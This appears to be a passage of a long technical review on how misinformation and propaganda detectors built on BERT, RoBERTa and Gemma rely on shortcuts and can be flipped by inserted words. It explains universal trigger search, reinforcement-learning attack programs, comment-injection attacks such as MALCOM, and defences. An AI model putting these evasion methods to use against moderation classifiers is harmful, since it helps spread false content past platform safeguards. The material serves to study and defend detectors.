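A fact-checking classifier can often choose the right label from the claim alone, although its verdict should also depend on the evidence. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on the claims in FEVER without any evidence, and it chose the correct label out of three for 61.7% of them, compared with 33.3% for guessing. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports almost the same figure, 61.5%, for RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, and 88.9% when the model also received the evidence.

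To find out which phrases gave the labels away, Schuster and colleagues ranked them by local mutual information:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × ln [ p(l | w) / p(l) ]

Here p(l) is the share of claims with label l, p(l | w) is that share among claims containing the phrase w, and p(w, l) measures how often the phrase and the label occur together. A phrase ranks high only if it is both common and skewed toward the label. Most of the top phrases for "refuted" were negations. Of the claims that contained "did not", 83% were refuted in the training set and 90% in the development set, which researchers use for testing. This happened because annotators had to turn true sentences into false claims, and the easiest way was to negate them.

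BERT had also learned from Wikipedia before this experiment, so it might have known some of the facts. Schuster and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model twice, once with word representations learned from general text and once with random ones, which contain no knowledge of the world. The model reached 57.3% accuracy with the learned representations and 54.1% with the random ones, so wording evidently accounted for most of the result.

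These give-away phrases are not topical words, and they make poor keyword insertions because adding a negation usually changes the correct label. The finding matters for insertion attacks because a classifier that relies on the claim's wording may also respond to added words that leave the claim's relation to the evidence unchanged, though Schuster and colleagues did not test this.

They constructed a test in which a claim's wording alone does not help predict its label. For each of 239 claims with evidence, they wrote a second pair that states contrary facts but has the same label. For example, the claim and evidence in one original pair both describe the actor Tim Roth as English, and those in the new pair both describe him as American. Swapping the evidence produces two further pairs with the opposite label. In the resulting 956 pairs, every phrase is equally common in supported and refuted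 claims. BERT's accuracy was 86.2% on the original FEVER pairs and 58.3% on these, where random guessing would give 50%. Some of that drop may have occurred because half the evidence contradicts what BERT had learned from Wikipedia.

Models can rely even more on wording when the claims come from the real world. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, RoBERTa did better when given only the claim than when given the claim and a second sentence. This was true on MultiFC and Liar-Plus, two collections of claims rated by fact-checkers. The second sentence in those data sets is not proper evidence, so the model had little to use except how people phrase false claims and whom they make them about.

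### Names tied to one period

A claim can become false while its wording stays the same. Schuster and colleagues mention the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had failed to win Wimbledon, which was true until July 2019. The people and places that false stories are about also change over time. In *Generalizing to the Future*, Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022) counted how often news items containing a particular name were fake on the Chinese platform Weibo.

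| Name | Items, 2010–2017 | Fake | Items, 2018 | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 29 | 3% | 144 | 67% |
| Lionel Messi | 8 | 0% | 95 | 89% |
| McDonald's | 24 | 54% | 53 | 100% |
| Nanjing | 158 | 69% | 51 | 8% |
| Beijing | 543 | 51% | 197 | 32% |

These shares can be converted into weights like those in the worked example. The naive Bayes weight of a name is the log-odds of "fake" among the items that contain it, minus the log-odds of "fake" among all items. About 25% of the Weibo items were fake in the earlier period and 20% in 2018. Donald Trump's name would have had a weight of about −2.2 in a detector trained on the earlier items, and about +2.1 in one trained on the 2018 items. The first weight is based on a single fake item out of 29; with two, it would have been about −1.5.

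A detector trained at the end of 2017 would thus have been more likely to rate posts about Trump as true, just as false ones became common. This would have helped the people who wrote the false posts without their trying, and an attacker could have exploited it by adding Trump's name to a false post about something else.

*Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset* (Murayama, Wakamiya and Aramaki, 2021) found the same pattern in English. Among headlines from 2007 to 2015 that fact-checkers had rated, 69% of those containing Barack Obama's name were labeled fake. Among posts about COVID-19 from 2020, 98% of those containing Donald Trump's name were labeled fake. In both collections, names were among the phrases most strongly associated with the fake label.

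These figures are all counts from training data, and neither study added a name to a text to measure how the score shifted. That omission matters mainly for encoders, where the same skewed counts could lead to a large shift, a small one, or one that appears only in certain texts. For a word-count detector, anyone can calculate the effect of an insertion from the weights.

### Testing on unfamiliar outlets

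If a detector has learned to recognise publishers, it should do much worse on articles from publishers that were absent from its training data. A source-separated test checks this by putting all of an outlet's articles in either the training set or the test set. Zhou and colleagues compared this test with the usual random split on a collection of news articles for which guessing would be right half the time. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 96.9% to 80.4%, and the accuracy of a logistic regression on headlines fell from 77.5% to 67.2%. The result also depended heavily on which outlets were in the test set. RoBERTa's accuracy had a standard deviation of almost 12 points over five different divisions of the outlets, so testing only one division could easily give a misleading answer.

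Propaganda detectors that work on whole articles have the same weakness. In *Proppy*, Barrón-Cedeño, Jaradat and colleagues (2019) trained a logistic regression on a corpus with only two propaganda outlets. With counts of words and short phrases as input, its F1 was 0.91 on new articles from outlets in the training data and 0.51 on articles from other outlets.

They then compiled a corpus of 51,294 articles from 10 propaganda outlets and 94 others, with labels taken from Media Bias/Fact Check, and trained on half of the outlets. On articles from the other half, word counts gave an F1 of 0.45, while counts of three-character sequences, which pick up word endings, punctuation and other marks of style, gave 0.64. The average F1 for word counts rose steadily from 0.03 with one propaganda outlet in the training data to 0.45 with five. The number of training articles also rose, so not all of this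 improvement is due to the greater variety of outlets.

Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues conclude that style matters more than topic in detecting propaganda. Their main experiment supports this, but three-character sequences still carry some information about topic, because they include pieces of every name in the text. Word counts also scored higher than character sequences (0.69 against 0.64) in one of their tests on unfamiliar outlets, which involved distinguishing trusted news, satire, hoaxes and propaganda. Adding a topical word would still add its character sequences to the text, although its effect would depend on many small weights instead of a single large one.

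Choosing articles on the same subject does not remove the problem. In *Reliable News or Propagandist News?*, Faye, Icard and colleagues (2026) used articles from five propaganda websites set up after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and mainstream articles selected by date and keyword to cover the same war. The two collections had similar distributions of broad topics. Yet in earlier tests on the English articles, RoBERTa had told the two collections apart with 99.7% accuracy and a TF-IDF model with 98.5%. Faye and colleagues regard such figures as a warning sign. If word counts are nearly enough to separate the two groups of outlets, their vocabulary must differ even when they write about the same events, and some of that vocabulary may have nothing to do with propaganda.

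A more recent detector may have a similar problem. *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.98 for a RoBERTa model that classifies articles as propaganda or not. Its data came from two corpora, combined to get enough examples. The first corpus supplied 350 of the 485 propaganda articles but only 13 of the 359 non-propaganda articles. A model that could only tell which corpus an article came from would therefore be right about 82% of the time. However, the detector agreed closely with three human annotators on 200 articles written by a language model, which belonged to neither corpus, so it had probably learned more than how to tell the corpora apart.

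A source-separated test can expose a shortcut but doesn't remove it from the detector. It can also miss a shortcut. If unreliable outlets everywhere write more about a certain celebrity, the name predicts the label as well for new outlets as for those in the training data, so the detector passes the test even though an attacker can still exploit the name. Testing on later dates, which Zhou and colleagues also recommend, can miss the shortcut too if the association lasts.

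### Reducing the weight of a shortcut

Balancing the training data would remove a shortcut at its source. In the worked example, the county's name appeared in 300 credible and 60 non-credible articles. Counting each of those 60 five times during training would make the two sides equal. Schuster and colleagues calculated such weights for all the phrases in FEVER's claims at once, giving more weight to claims in which a give-away phrase occurs with an unexpected label. After re-weighting, the share of "did not" claims that were refuted fell from 83% to 35%, close to the one third expected with three labels. But re-weighting also makes the detector depend heavily on a few unusual examples.

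Another approach lets a second model absorb the shortcut. In *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), a very small version of BERT serves as a weak model, on the assumption that it will learn mainly the easy cues. The main model trains in combination with it, and so has less reason to learn the same cues again. Zhu and colleagues do something similar for names. They train one model that receives only the names in an item and another that receives the whole text, and combine the two outputs:

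probability of "fake" = σ(0.8 × r_text + 0.2 × r_names)

where each r is a model's output in log-odds and σ converts log-odds into a probability. After training, they discard the model for names and use only r_text. Their method also deletes or masks some words and names at random during training, so the gain does not come from the second model alone.

Murayama and colleagues instead changed the input, replacing each person's name with the position or occupation listed in Wikidata, a public database. "Barack Obama" in a 2015 headline and "Donald Trump" in a 2020 post both become "President of the United States".

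The table gives the accuracy of a BERT model, in per cent, before and after each remedy. The harder tests are the balanced FEVER pairs in the first two rows, other data sets in the third, and posts from a later year in the fourth.

| Remedy | Harder test | Ordinary test |
|---|---|---|
| Re-weighting the claims | 58.3 → 61.6 | 86.2 → 84.6 |
| Training with a weak model | 55.1 → 60.0 | 85.6 → 82.0 |
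| Replacing names with roles | COVID-19 posts: 53.0 → 68.9; celebrity news: 66.0 → 59.0 | 68.1 → 67.5 |
| Discarding the model for names | 84.7 → 85.5 | none reported |

The improvements on FEVER are small. Even after the remedy, both models' accuracy on the balanced pairs is much closer to chance than to their accuracy on the ordinary test. *Learning from others' mistakes* also describes a milder version of its method, which loses only 0.3 points on the ordinary test but gains 2.7 points instead of 4.8 on the balanced test.

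Replacing names with roles produced one of the largest gains, but the effect depends on the data. The detector in the table was trained on fact-checked headlines. The replacement improved its results on posts about COVID-19, where politicians feature prominently, but worsened them on celebrity news. Murayama and colleagues point out that the celebrity data set shares few Wikidata roles with the others, so the detector had learned little about the roles in it. The data sets differ in subject and format as well as date, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from removing outdated names.

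Zhu and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, discarding the model for names, with five detectors on Weibo, and all five improved on posts from the following year. The gains were generally smaller on English celebrity news, where articles average about 600 words instead of 120 and a single name matters less. They then ran the detectors on ten months of real-world data from 2021, with about 40 genuine items for every fake one. F1 for fake news rose by 1.1% to 6.5% relative to the original detectors, while the accuracy of one detector fell by 0.8%. Their best version now runs in a system that processes thousands of suspicious items a day.

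It is unclear how well these measures would stop an insertion attack. Replacing names with roles prevents an attacker from exploiting one particular president's name, but the detector also gives the role a weight, which any president's name now triggers. The replacement leaves topical words that are not names unchanged. A fact-checker also can't discard all names, because it has to know whom a claim is about before comparing it with the evidence.

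If most posts about a celebrity really are false, using the topic makes a detector more accurate on average, which is a reason to keep topical weights. Removing them lowers accuracy, as it did for three of the four remedies in the table. The benefit lasts only while new posts containing the name resemble the old ones, and an attacker can change that by adding the name to a post about something else. An operator needs to compare the ordinary accuracy lost with the number of attacks prevented, but these four studies don't allow that comparison because none of them measured a flip rate before and after the remedy.

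### Features closer to the definition of propaganda

Propaganda is characterised by its methods of persuasion, so a detector could look for those methods directly. Faye and colleagues built a small neural network that receives 300 numbers summarising an article's vocabulary and 35 more, supplied by existing classifiers, that describe its genre, its topic and how often it uses each of 23 persuasion techniques. The collections differ considerably in genre alone. More than three quarters of the propaganda articles count as opinion, and the mainstream collection has over six times the proportion of straight reporting.

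They compared this hybrid with a version that uses vocabulary only, on four ways of dividing the data.

| Test articles | Hybrid, accuracy | Hybrid, F1 | Vocabulary only, accuracy | Vocabulary only, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.08% | 0.875 | 79.45% | 0.885 |
| Unfamiliar outlets | 79.45% | 0.884 | 20.54% | 0 |
| Different political leaning | 69.86% | 0.817 | 79.45% | 0.885 |
| Lower-credibility mainstream outlets | 79.45% | 0.870 | 20.54% | 0 |

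The added features may help the detector less than Faye and colleagues conclude. They judge the hybrid more robust because the vocabulary-only version scores very poorly on two of the four tests, but that version seems to have given every article in a test the same answer. If 79.45% of the test articles are propaganda, a program that always answers "propaganda" gets an accuracy of 79.45% and an F1 of 0.885, and one that never does gets 20.54% and 0. The vocabulary-only version matches one of these results on every test. The hybrid avoided the worse result, but its accuracy never exceeded that of always answering "propaganda", and on the political test it was almost ten points lower.

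Classifiers for persuasion techniques can also rely on shortcuts. Jose and colleagues trained six classifiers, each to detect one technique in a sentence, with an average F1 of 0.82. Among the errors, they found that the classifier for flag-waving (playing on national or group feeling to justify something) reacted to phrases such as "our state" regardless of context. It flagged a sentence in which someone was thankful to be safe after an earthquake and was praying for "our state". The loaded-language classifier flagged a routine report that sugar prices were languishing.

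A detector that counts techniques would inherit such errors from the classifiers that supply the counts. If the Harrowmere council wrote "our community" in its notice about the water, a flag-waving classifier might add one to the count, and the notice would look slightly more like propaganda for a reason that seems to fit the definition. This is an inference from an error analysis, because Jose and colleagues examined sentences that already contained the phrases and did not add any. Przybyła and colleagues changed the verdicts of propaganda detectors, but with programs that mostly replace words. None of the propaganda studies described here tested insertion directly by adding a topical word to otherwise unchanged texts and comparing its effect with that of control words. Such a study may exist elsewhere, but for now the evidence that topical words can flip a propaganda verdict consists of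 correlations and insertion experiments with other kinds of classifier.

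## Trigger words found by search

Liang and colleagues looked for phrases typical of a class. A program can instead search a detector's whole vocabulary for any word that changes how the detector classifies a text, even if the word seems unrelated to the label. A word or short phrase found this way is called a trigger, and a universal trigger works on many texts. An attacker can add a universal trigger to every post or share it with people who know nothing about classifiers.

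The standard search method comes from Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They mention that an attacker could attach a sentence to a fake news article to make a classifier accept the article as legitimate, but their experiments on classifiers used film reviews and pairs of short sentences.

### How the search works

The search minimises a loss, which is a number that falls as the detector gives more probability to the class the attacker wants. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is that probability. If a detector gives the false Harrowmere item a probability of 0.25 of being credible, the loss is 1.39. If an added word raises the probability to 0.52, the loss falls to 0.65 and the item passes. To find a universal trigger, the program averages the loss over a whole collection of texts:

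t* = the trigger t that minimises the average, over all texts x, of L(ỹ, f(t; x))

Here (t; x) is the text x with the trigger t in front of it, f gives the detector's probabilities, ỹ is the class the attacker wants, and L is the loss.

Trying every possible trigger would take too long. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are 27 trillion three-word triggers. The program therefore uses gradients, which requires white-box access. A neural network represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers, and the gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each of those numbers. If e is the embedding of the current trigger word, e′ that of a candidate replacement and g the gradient averaged over a batch of texts, then

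change in loss ≈ (e′ − e) · g

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which assumes the loss changes linearly. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with e = (0.2, 0.5) and g = (−2, 1). For a candidate at (0.7, 0.4), the difference is (0.5, −0.1) and the predicted change is −1.0 − 0.1 = −1.1, so the word should help the attacker. For a candidate at (0.1, 0.9), the predicted change is 0.2 + 0.4 = +0.6, so the word should not help. Scoring the entire vocabulary this way takes less computation than running the detector once.

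Wallace and colleagues start with a filler trigger, such as "the" repeated three times. They put it in front of a batch of texts, compute the gradient and use it to rank all possible replacements for each position. This ranking is approximate and can be badly wrong for words whose embeddings are far apart, so the program tries the highest-ranked candidates on the batch and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss. It then repeats this with new batches until the trigger stops changing. Finally, they test the trigger on texts not used in the search.

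The objective does not include the correct label of the edited text. The search therefore cannot distinguish a word that fools the detector from one that makes the attacker's preferred label correct, because both lower the loss.

### What one to three words did

For film reviews, Wallace and colleagues barred opinion words from their triggers because these would change a review's correct label. They found a meaningless three-word string that, when placed in front of favourable reviews, lowered the accuracy of a BiLSTM from 86.2% to 29.1%, a flip rate of at least 66%. A trigger for unfavourable reviews lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers were more effective, with accuracy on favourable reviews falling to 46% with one word and 13% with ten.

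The other task, which resembles fact-checking, is to decide whether the first of two sentences entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Placing any one of the five best trigger words before the second sentence lowered accuracy on entailed pairs from about 90% to below 2% in all three models tested, including one that the search had not used.

Some of the triggers were negations, which may well have changed the correct answer. But another trigger, a noun for a sporting contest, reduced accuracy on entailed pairs to below 1% in all three models. Adding a sports word seems unlikely to turn an entailed sentence into a contradiction, so this looks more like a real error caused by a topical word.

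Wallace and colleagues traced these triggers to shortcuts in the training data. They ranked words by pointwise mutual information, ln [ p(l | w) / p(l) ], and the triggers ranked high. Schuster and colleagues used the same measure for FEVER, but multiplied it by a factor for how common the phrase is. When Wallace and colleagues skipped the search and inserted the words most strongly associated with "contradiction", accuracy on entailed pairs fell to between 1% and 4% in the model they tested. An attacker with the training data could therefore have found these words by counting, with no access to the model.

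Triggers worked much less well in the opposite direction, lowering accuracy on contradictory pairs by an average of only 8 to 19 points. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. A universal trigger cannot exploit this, because a fixed word cannot increase the overlap for every pair. Someone trying to get a false claim past a fact-checking model would need this harder direction, since the verdict they want, "supported", is the equivalent of entailment.

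### Triggers that reverse the claim

Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, applied the method to a fact-checker, a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on FEVER's three labels. They searched for single words to put in front of a claim, leaving the evidence unchanged. Of the 18 most effective triggers (three for each of the six ways to change one label into another), 8 were negation words.

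Adding a negation to a supported claim usually reverses its meaning, so the fact-checker is right to change its verdict to "refuted". The average F1 on supported claims fell from 0.938 to 0.060 with the ten best triggers for this change, but the drop comes largely from correct verdicts on claims whose meaning had changed.

To discourage such words, Atanasova and colleagues added a second term to the search. The paper's abstract calls it an entailment loss, but the method it describes uses a model that scores how similar two sentences are in meaning, from 0 to 5. If o is a word's embedding in that model and g′ the gradient of the loss for a perfect similarity score, the program looks for the replacement that minimises

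(e′ − e) · g + (o′ − o) · g′

They rescaled both losses to the same range and weighted the fact-checker's loss at 0.6 and the similarity model's at 0.4. With equal weights, the similarity term tended to keep the starting word from changing during the search.

The table gives the fact-checker's F1 on each kind of claim, averaged over the ten best triggers.

| Original label → label sought | No trigger | Trigger from the original search | Trigger from the search with a similarity term |
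|---|---|---|---|
| Supported → refuted | 0.938 | 0.060 | 0.702 |
| Supported → not enough information | 0.938 | 0.611 | 0.717 |
| Refuted → supported | 0.846 | 0.749 | 0.778 |
| Refuted → not enough information | 0.846 | 0.715 | 0.779 |
| Not enough information → refuted | 0.817 | 0.685 | 0.780 |
| Not enough information → supported | 0.817 | 0.793 | 0.821 |

Most of the apparent damage in the first row disappeared once the search penalised changes of meaning. Even the revised average F1 of 0.702 is too low, because one of the ten triggers was still a negation, with an F1 of 0.048. Without it, the average would be about 0.77. Across all six rows, the overall F1 was 0.866 without triggers, 0.602 with the original triggers and 0.763 with those from the revised search.

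The third row, in which a false claim comes to be labelled as supported, matters most for misinformation. The revised search lowered F1 there by about 7 points. Several of the triggers were ordinary function words, and Atanasova and colleagues report no control insertions, so part of the fall could come from putting any stray word at the start of a claim. In the last row, where the attacker also seeks the label "supported", the revised triggers did not lower F1. Both results fit Wallace and colleagues' finding that it is hard to push a model towards entailment with one fixed word.

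A stray word in front of a claim also looks odd, so Atanasova and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator, to take a piece of evidence and five triggers and write a new claim containing at least one of the triggers. Another model discarded claims that did not seem to have the intended label. Two people then labelled the remaining claims and rated their quality, and a third settled disagreements.

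The fact-checker's F1 fell from 0.866 on the original claims to 0.635 on the 156 claims written with triggers from the revised search, a relative fall of about 27%, although the paper states 23.8%. These 156 claims scored 4.63 out of 5 for quality. Claims written with the original triggers reduced F1 further, to 0.534, but scored slightly lower for quality (4.33).

GPT-2 wrote these claims as new sentences, so they are not keyword insertions, and something other than the triggers may have made them difficult. GPT-2 was meant to write 52 refuted claims with the revised triggers, but the annotators found only 28 in the whole set. A fact-checker might do badly on GPT-2's claims even without a trigger. Testing this would require claims that GPT-2 wrote from random words, and the study included none.

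### How BODEGA scores an attack

Universal triggers are the same for every text. Most attack programs instead search for a different edit for each text, and BODEGA compares eight of them on its four tasks, with the BiLSTM, BERT and the two sizes of Gemma as detectors. Przybyła and colleagues ran every program against every detector on about 400 texts per task, and scored each edited text as

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

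Confusion is 1 if the verdict changed and 0 if not, and a language model called BLEURT supplies the semantic similarity. For longer texts, the program pairs up the sentences of the two versions and averages their similarities. Character similarity is

1 − (smallest number of single-character edits) / (length of the longer text)

For a pure insertion, the number of edits equals the number of characters added. If the original has n characters and the attacker adds k, the formula simplifies to n / (n + k). Adding 12 characters gives 108 / 120 = 0.90 for a 108-character sentence and 3,000 / 3,012 = 0.996 for a 3,000-character article.

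Averaging over sentences favours long texts even more. Suppose BLEURT gives the sentence with the added word a similarity of 0.70. If that sentence is the whole text, a successful attack scores 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63. If it is the only changed sentence in a 25-sentence article, semantic similarity is 0.988 and the score is 0.98. A higher score for news than for propaganda therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the news detector is easier to fool. The share of changed verdicts is better for comparing tasks.

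BODEGA reports the share of changed verdicts in two ways. Untargeted tests count any change, including one that corrects an earlier mistake. Targeted tests include only texts the detector correctly flagged before the edit. The targeted share is therefore a flip rate for flagged items, except that no one has checked whether the original label is still correct after the edit.

### What BODEGA found

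In untargeted tests averaged over the four detectors, BERT-ATTACK, the best program overall, changed 90% of verdicts on hyperpartisan articles, 83% on claims, 72% on propaganda sentences and 62% on rumour threads. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that threads are hard to attack because they contain many posts, each with its own signs of credibility, so an attacker may have to change several. Attacks on short texts needed fewer queries, averaging 76 for a propaganda sentence and 153 for a claim, compared with 860 for a thread.

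Genetic, an evolutionary search program, keeps a population of altered versions of the text, and copies and combines the most promising ones until one changes the detector's verdict. It scored highest on propaganda sentences (0.49, against 0.46 for BERT-ATTACK) but needed about 887 queries per sentence.

The most widely quoted finding is that attacks on Gemma were up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT. That figure comes only from fact-checking, where the best targeted score was 0.52 against the larger Gemma and 0.41 against BERT. The table gives the best targeted score for each task and the results for BAE, the only one of the eight programs described as inserting new words as well as replacing existing ones.

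| Task | Best score, BERT | Best score, Gemma 7B | Verdicts changed by BAE, BERT | Verdicts changed by BAE, Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda in sentences | 0.50 | 0.53 | 20% | 32% |
| Claims against evidence | 0.41 | 0.52 | 27% | 31% |
| Rumours in threads | 0.39 | 0.44 | 44% | 53% |
| Hyperpartisan articles | 0.57 | 0.31 | 34% | 18% |

On news articles, Gemma was much harder to attack than BERT. The difference on propaganda was small, and the targeted test there probably involved no more than about 120 sentences. The results support Przybyła and colleagues' conclusion that newer and more accurate models are not necessarily more robust, but the researchers do not determine why. The models differ in fine-tuning as well as size, because the researchers fine-tuned Gemma with a method that uses fewer computing resources and reduced numerical precision.

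The BODEGA paper examines the 20 highest-scoring successful edits by BERT-ATTACK against the BiLSTM in each task. Of these 80 edits, 14 changed the meaning so much that the original label might no longer apply: 8 in rumour threads, 5 in claims, 1 in a news article and none in propaganda sentences. One edit made a true claim false by changing a single character in a film's year, from 1986 to 1987. Because these edits had the best BODEGA scores, the proportion of invalid attacks among all successful attacks could well be higher.

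BODEGA gives only indirect evidence about keyword insertion, because its programs mostly replace words. Even the results for BAE do not separate insertions from replacements. They show that changing a few words can flip a misinformation detector's classification, but a program limited to insertions might do better or worse.

### Programs that learn, and limits on attempts

An experienced attacker would reuse what worked on earlier posts. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Know Thine Enemy*, simulate this with XARELLO, a program that uses reinforcement learning to find which replacements work against a particular detector. During an adaptation phase, it edits practice texts one word or word fragment at a time, choosing from 20 candidates for each position. Its reward is 1 when the detector's verdict changes, and otherwise the amount by which the detector's score moved in the desired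 direction. In the attack phase, the program stops learning and applies what it has learned to new texts.

The table compares XARELLO with BERT-ATTACK in untargeted tests against BERT. Each cell gives the share of verdicts changed and the average number of queries per text.

| Task | BERT-ATTACK | XARELLO before adaptation | XARELLO after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda in sentences | 69.7%, 80 queries | 76.9%, 90 queries | 96.2%, 30 queries |
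| Claims against evidence | 77.0%, 147 queries | 86.2%, 74 queries | 99.5%, 7 queries |
| Rumours in threads | 43.9%, 774 queries | 33.3%, 764 queries | 43.6%, 632 queries |
| Hyperpartisan articles | 96.5%, 648 queries | 56.0%, 600 queries | 58.3%, 564 queries |

Practice helped most on short texts. On news articles, XARELLO remained well behind BERT-ATTACK, probably because a long article allows about 10,000 single replacements and the practice sessions covered too few of them. On short texts, Gemma was no more resistant than BERT. After adapting to the smaller Gemma model, XARELLO changed 98.6% of the model's propaganda verdicts with an average of 15 queries.

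The figure of seven queries per claim excludes the queries XARELLO makes while practising. For fact-checking, it practised on 3,200 texts in each of 20 rounds, with 5 to 25 attempts per text in each round, which adds up to at least 320,000 queries. A single account posting 100 times a day, the upper end of the estimates for social networks, would need almost nine years to make that many. The seven-query figure is realistic only for a large organisation with many accounts, or for an attacker who can practise on a good copy of the detector. An update to the detector could also make some of the practice useless.

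Przybyła and colleagues examined 67 successful edits of propaganda sentences and found that XARELLO often replaced fragments of words, sometimes producing non-words. It also replaced emotionally charged words with pronouns or bland nouns, and about half of those replacements made the sentence ungrammatical. Replacing a charged word may also make the detector's new verdict correct, because a sentence that was propaganda only because of its loaded language is no longer propaganda without it.

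TREPAT, the program that Przybyła and colleagues designed for a limit of 50 queries per text, splits a text into fragments and uses a language model to rephrase, simplify or restyle each one. The rewrites usually contain more changes than necessary, so the program compares them with the original and breaks them down into small replacements. It then applies these one after another, keeping the five versions that have moved the detector's score furthest, until the verdict changes or the queries run out. According to Przybyła and colleagues, TREPAT outperforms earlier programs under such limits, especially on news articles.

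Neither program tests keyword insertion. XARELLO can only replace words. TREPAT discards changes that only add or only delete text, because they often arise when the language model has moved a phrase, and applying only half of the move can destroy the meaning. The designers of both programs left insertion out for practical reasons, and their results do not suggest that it is ineffective.

A universal trigger that also worked on the platform's detector would avoid the query limit, since the attacker could do all the searching on their own model and submit each post once. Wallace and colleagues found that triggers transferred to models with different designs, but those models were trained on the same data set. Przybyła and colleagues say that adversarial examples work only on the model for which they were found, and point out that platforms probably use newer models and private data. Both could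 be right, because a trigger based on a shortcut should transfer to any detector whose training data contain the same shortcut, while one that exploits a peculiarity of a single model should not. Testing triggers from public corpora on a detector trained on a platform's own data would show which kind is more common.

A trigger's position may matter less than one would expect. Wallace and colleagues also attacked question-answering models, using triggers designed to go before a passage. Many still worked when moved to the end, and for "why" questions the success rate rose from 31.6% to 37.4%. A filter that checks only the start of a text would miss triggers placed at the end.

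### Retraining on triggers

In adversarial training, the developer runs an attack on the detector, adds the altered texts to the training data with their correct labels, and retrains the detector. Like balancing the training data, this stops the trigger from predicting the label. Such retraining restored Lowd and Meek's spam filters and most of Gröndahl and colleagues' hate speech detectors, but only against the kinds of words used in the retraining.

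Removing one trigger probably leaves others. Wallace and colleagues started their search from several random points and reached similar final losses, which they took to mean that a model has many effective triggers. A developer should therefore repeat the search on the retrained detector and report the new flip rate, since testing only the old triggers would make the defence look better than it is. The developer should also check the altered texts before adding them to the training data. If a negation has reversed a claim but the developer keeps the old label, the detector learns to ignore negation.

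*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) combines retraining with a search for natural-sounding triggers, because simple rules can catch the garbled strings that earlier searches found. Its experiments cover only sentiment analysis, so they do not show how well the defence would work for misinformation. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had already reported triggers that were effective and seemed natural to human readers.

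### Detectors of altered text

A platform can also check a text for tampering before trusting the detector's verdict. One simple check uses perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. A meaningless string of three words should raise perplexity sharply, but a single word may not. In Atanasova and colleagues' experiments, claims averaged a perplexity of 11.92 without a trigger and 12.96 with one. Individual claims varied far more than that, with a standard deviation of about 46 even without triggers. For triggers meant to make refuted claims look supported, the average fell slightly, from 12.14 to 11.91. A threshold strict enough to catch these additions would also reject many ordinary claims.

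Guided Perturbation Sensitivity hides the words that matter most to the classifier and measures how much the classifier's internal representation of the text changes. It is based on the idea that words planted by an attacker cause larger changes than words that are important for ordinary reasons. The method seems well suited to keyword insertion, because hiding the added word nearly restores the original text. But an honest text can also depend on one word. If the Harrowmere council writes that its water is not unsafe, hiding "not" reverses the statement, so a good fact-checker's representation should change a lot.

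RedHerring (2025) showed that added words can make detectors of altered text raise false alarms. An attacker could add such words to harmless posts until moderators stopped trusting the detector, and then send the real attack.

False alarms are a problem even without sabotage, because most posts are unaltered. Suppose 100 of 100,000 posts contain an inserted trigger, and the alarm detects 90 of them but also goes off for 5% of the rest. It would flag 4,995 unaltered posts, and fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. Blocking every flagged post would do far more harm than the attack. Przybyła and colleagues recommend using classifiers to prioritize items for human moderators, and an alarm for altered text could be used the same way.

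## Words added in comments, padding and evidence

An attacker can sometimes change a detector's verdict on an article without editing the disputed claim. Many detectors also take in readers' replies or documents retrieved from a database, and outsiders can write both. An attacker who controls the article can add true sentences around the false claim.

### How detectors combine an article with its replies

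Developers include replies because readers often challenge false stories. If the Harrowmere item drew ten replies, several might mention that the council had published its test results.

Le, Wang and Lee (2020), in *MALCOM*, attacked five neural networks that handle replies in different ways. Two average the replies and join the result to a numerical summary of the article. A third processes the replies in order before joining them to the article, and a fourth, dEFEND, learns which parts of the article and which replies to consider together. The fifth, a simplified version of the CSI detector, receives only the replies.

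When a detector averages the replies to a post, an added reply has a weight of 1 / (n + 1), where n is the number of replies already there. It makes up a tenth of the average under a post with nine replies and all of it under a post with none. An attacker therefore has the most influence just after publication, which is also when a platform most wants a verdict.

A stranger's comment can't change whether Harrowmere's water is safe, so adding one nearly always preserves the article's correct label. But a detector that ignored every comment would also miss genuine corrections, so it has to respond to some added text and ignore the rest.

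### Topical words in a copied comment

MALCOM is a program that writes a new comment for each article. It first learns to imitate real comments. A second network then penalises comments that look artificial, and another term in the training penalises those that stray from the topics of the headlines. Gradients from a detector push the wording towards the verdict the attacker wants. Le and colleagues tested MALCOM on celebrity news checked by GossipCop and on PHEME, a collection of Twitter rumours and non-rumours about breaking events.

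They compared it with two simpler attacks. One copies a real comment from a similar training article that has the desired label. The other puts a universal trigger in front of that copied comment, using Wallace and colleagues' search, limited to the 30 words most typical of the article's topic. This second attack is a keyword insertion, and the copied comment without the trigger is its control.

The table gives the percentage of articles that the detector labelled "real" after the attack. The attacker had full access to one detector, and the averages cover five others that the attacker had not used.

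| Added text | GossipCop, known detector | GossipCop, other detectors | PHEME, known detector | PHEME, other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied comment | 49.7 | 72.5 | 78.4 | 74.6 |
| Copied comment with topical trigger | 92.9 | 77.0 | 95.1 | 77.2 |
| Comment written by MALCOM | 98.1 | 92.1 | 96.6 | 86.5 |

The topical words added 43 and 17 percentage points against the known detector, but only about 5 and 3 points against the others. All the detectors were trained on the same data, so the words seem to have worked more because of peculiarities in the known detector than because of shortcuts in the data.

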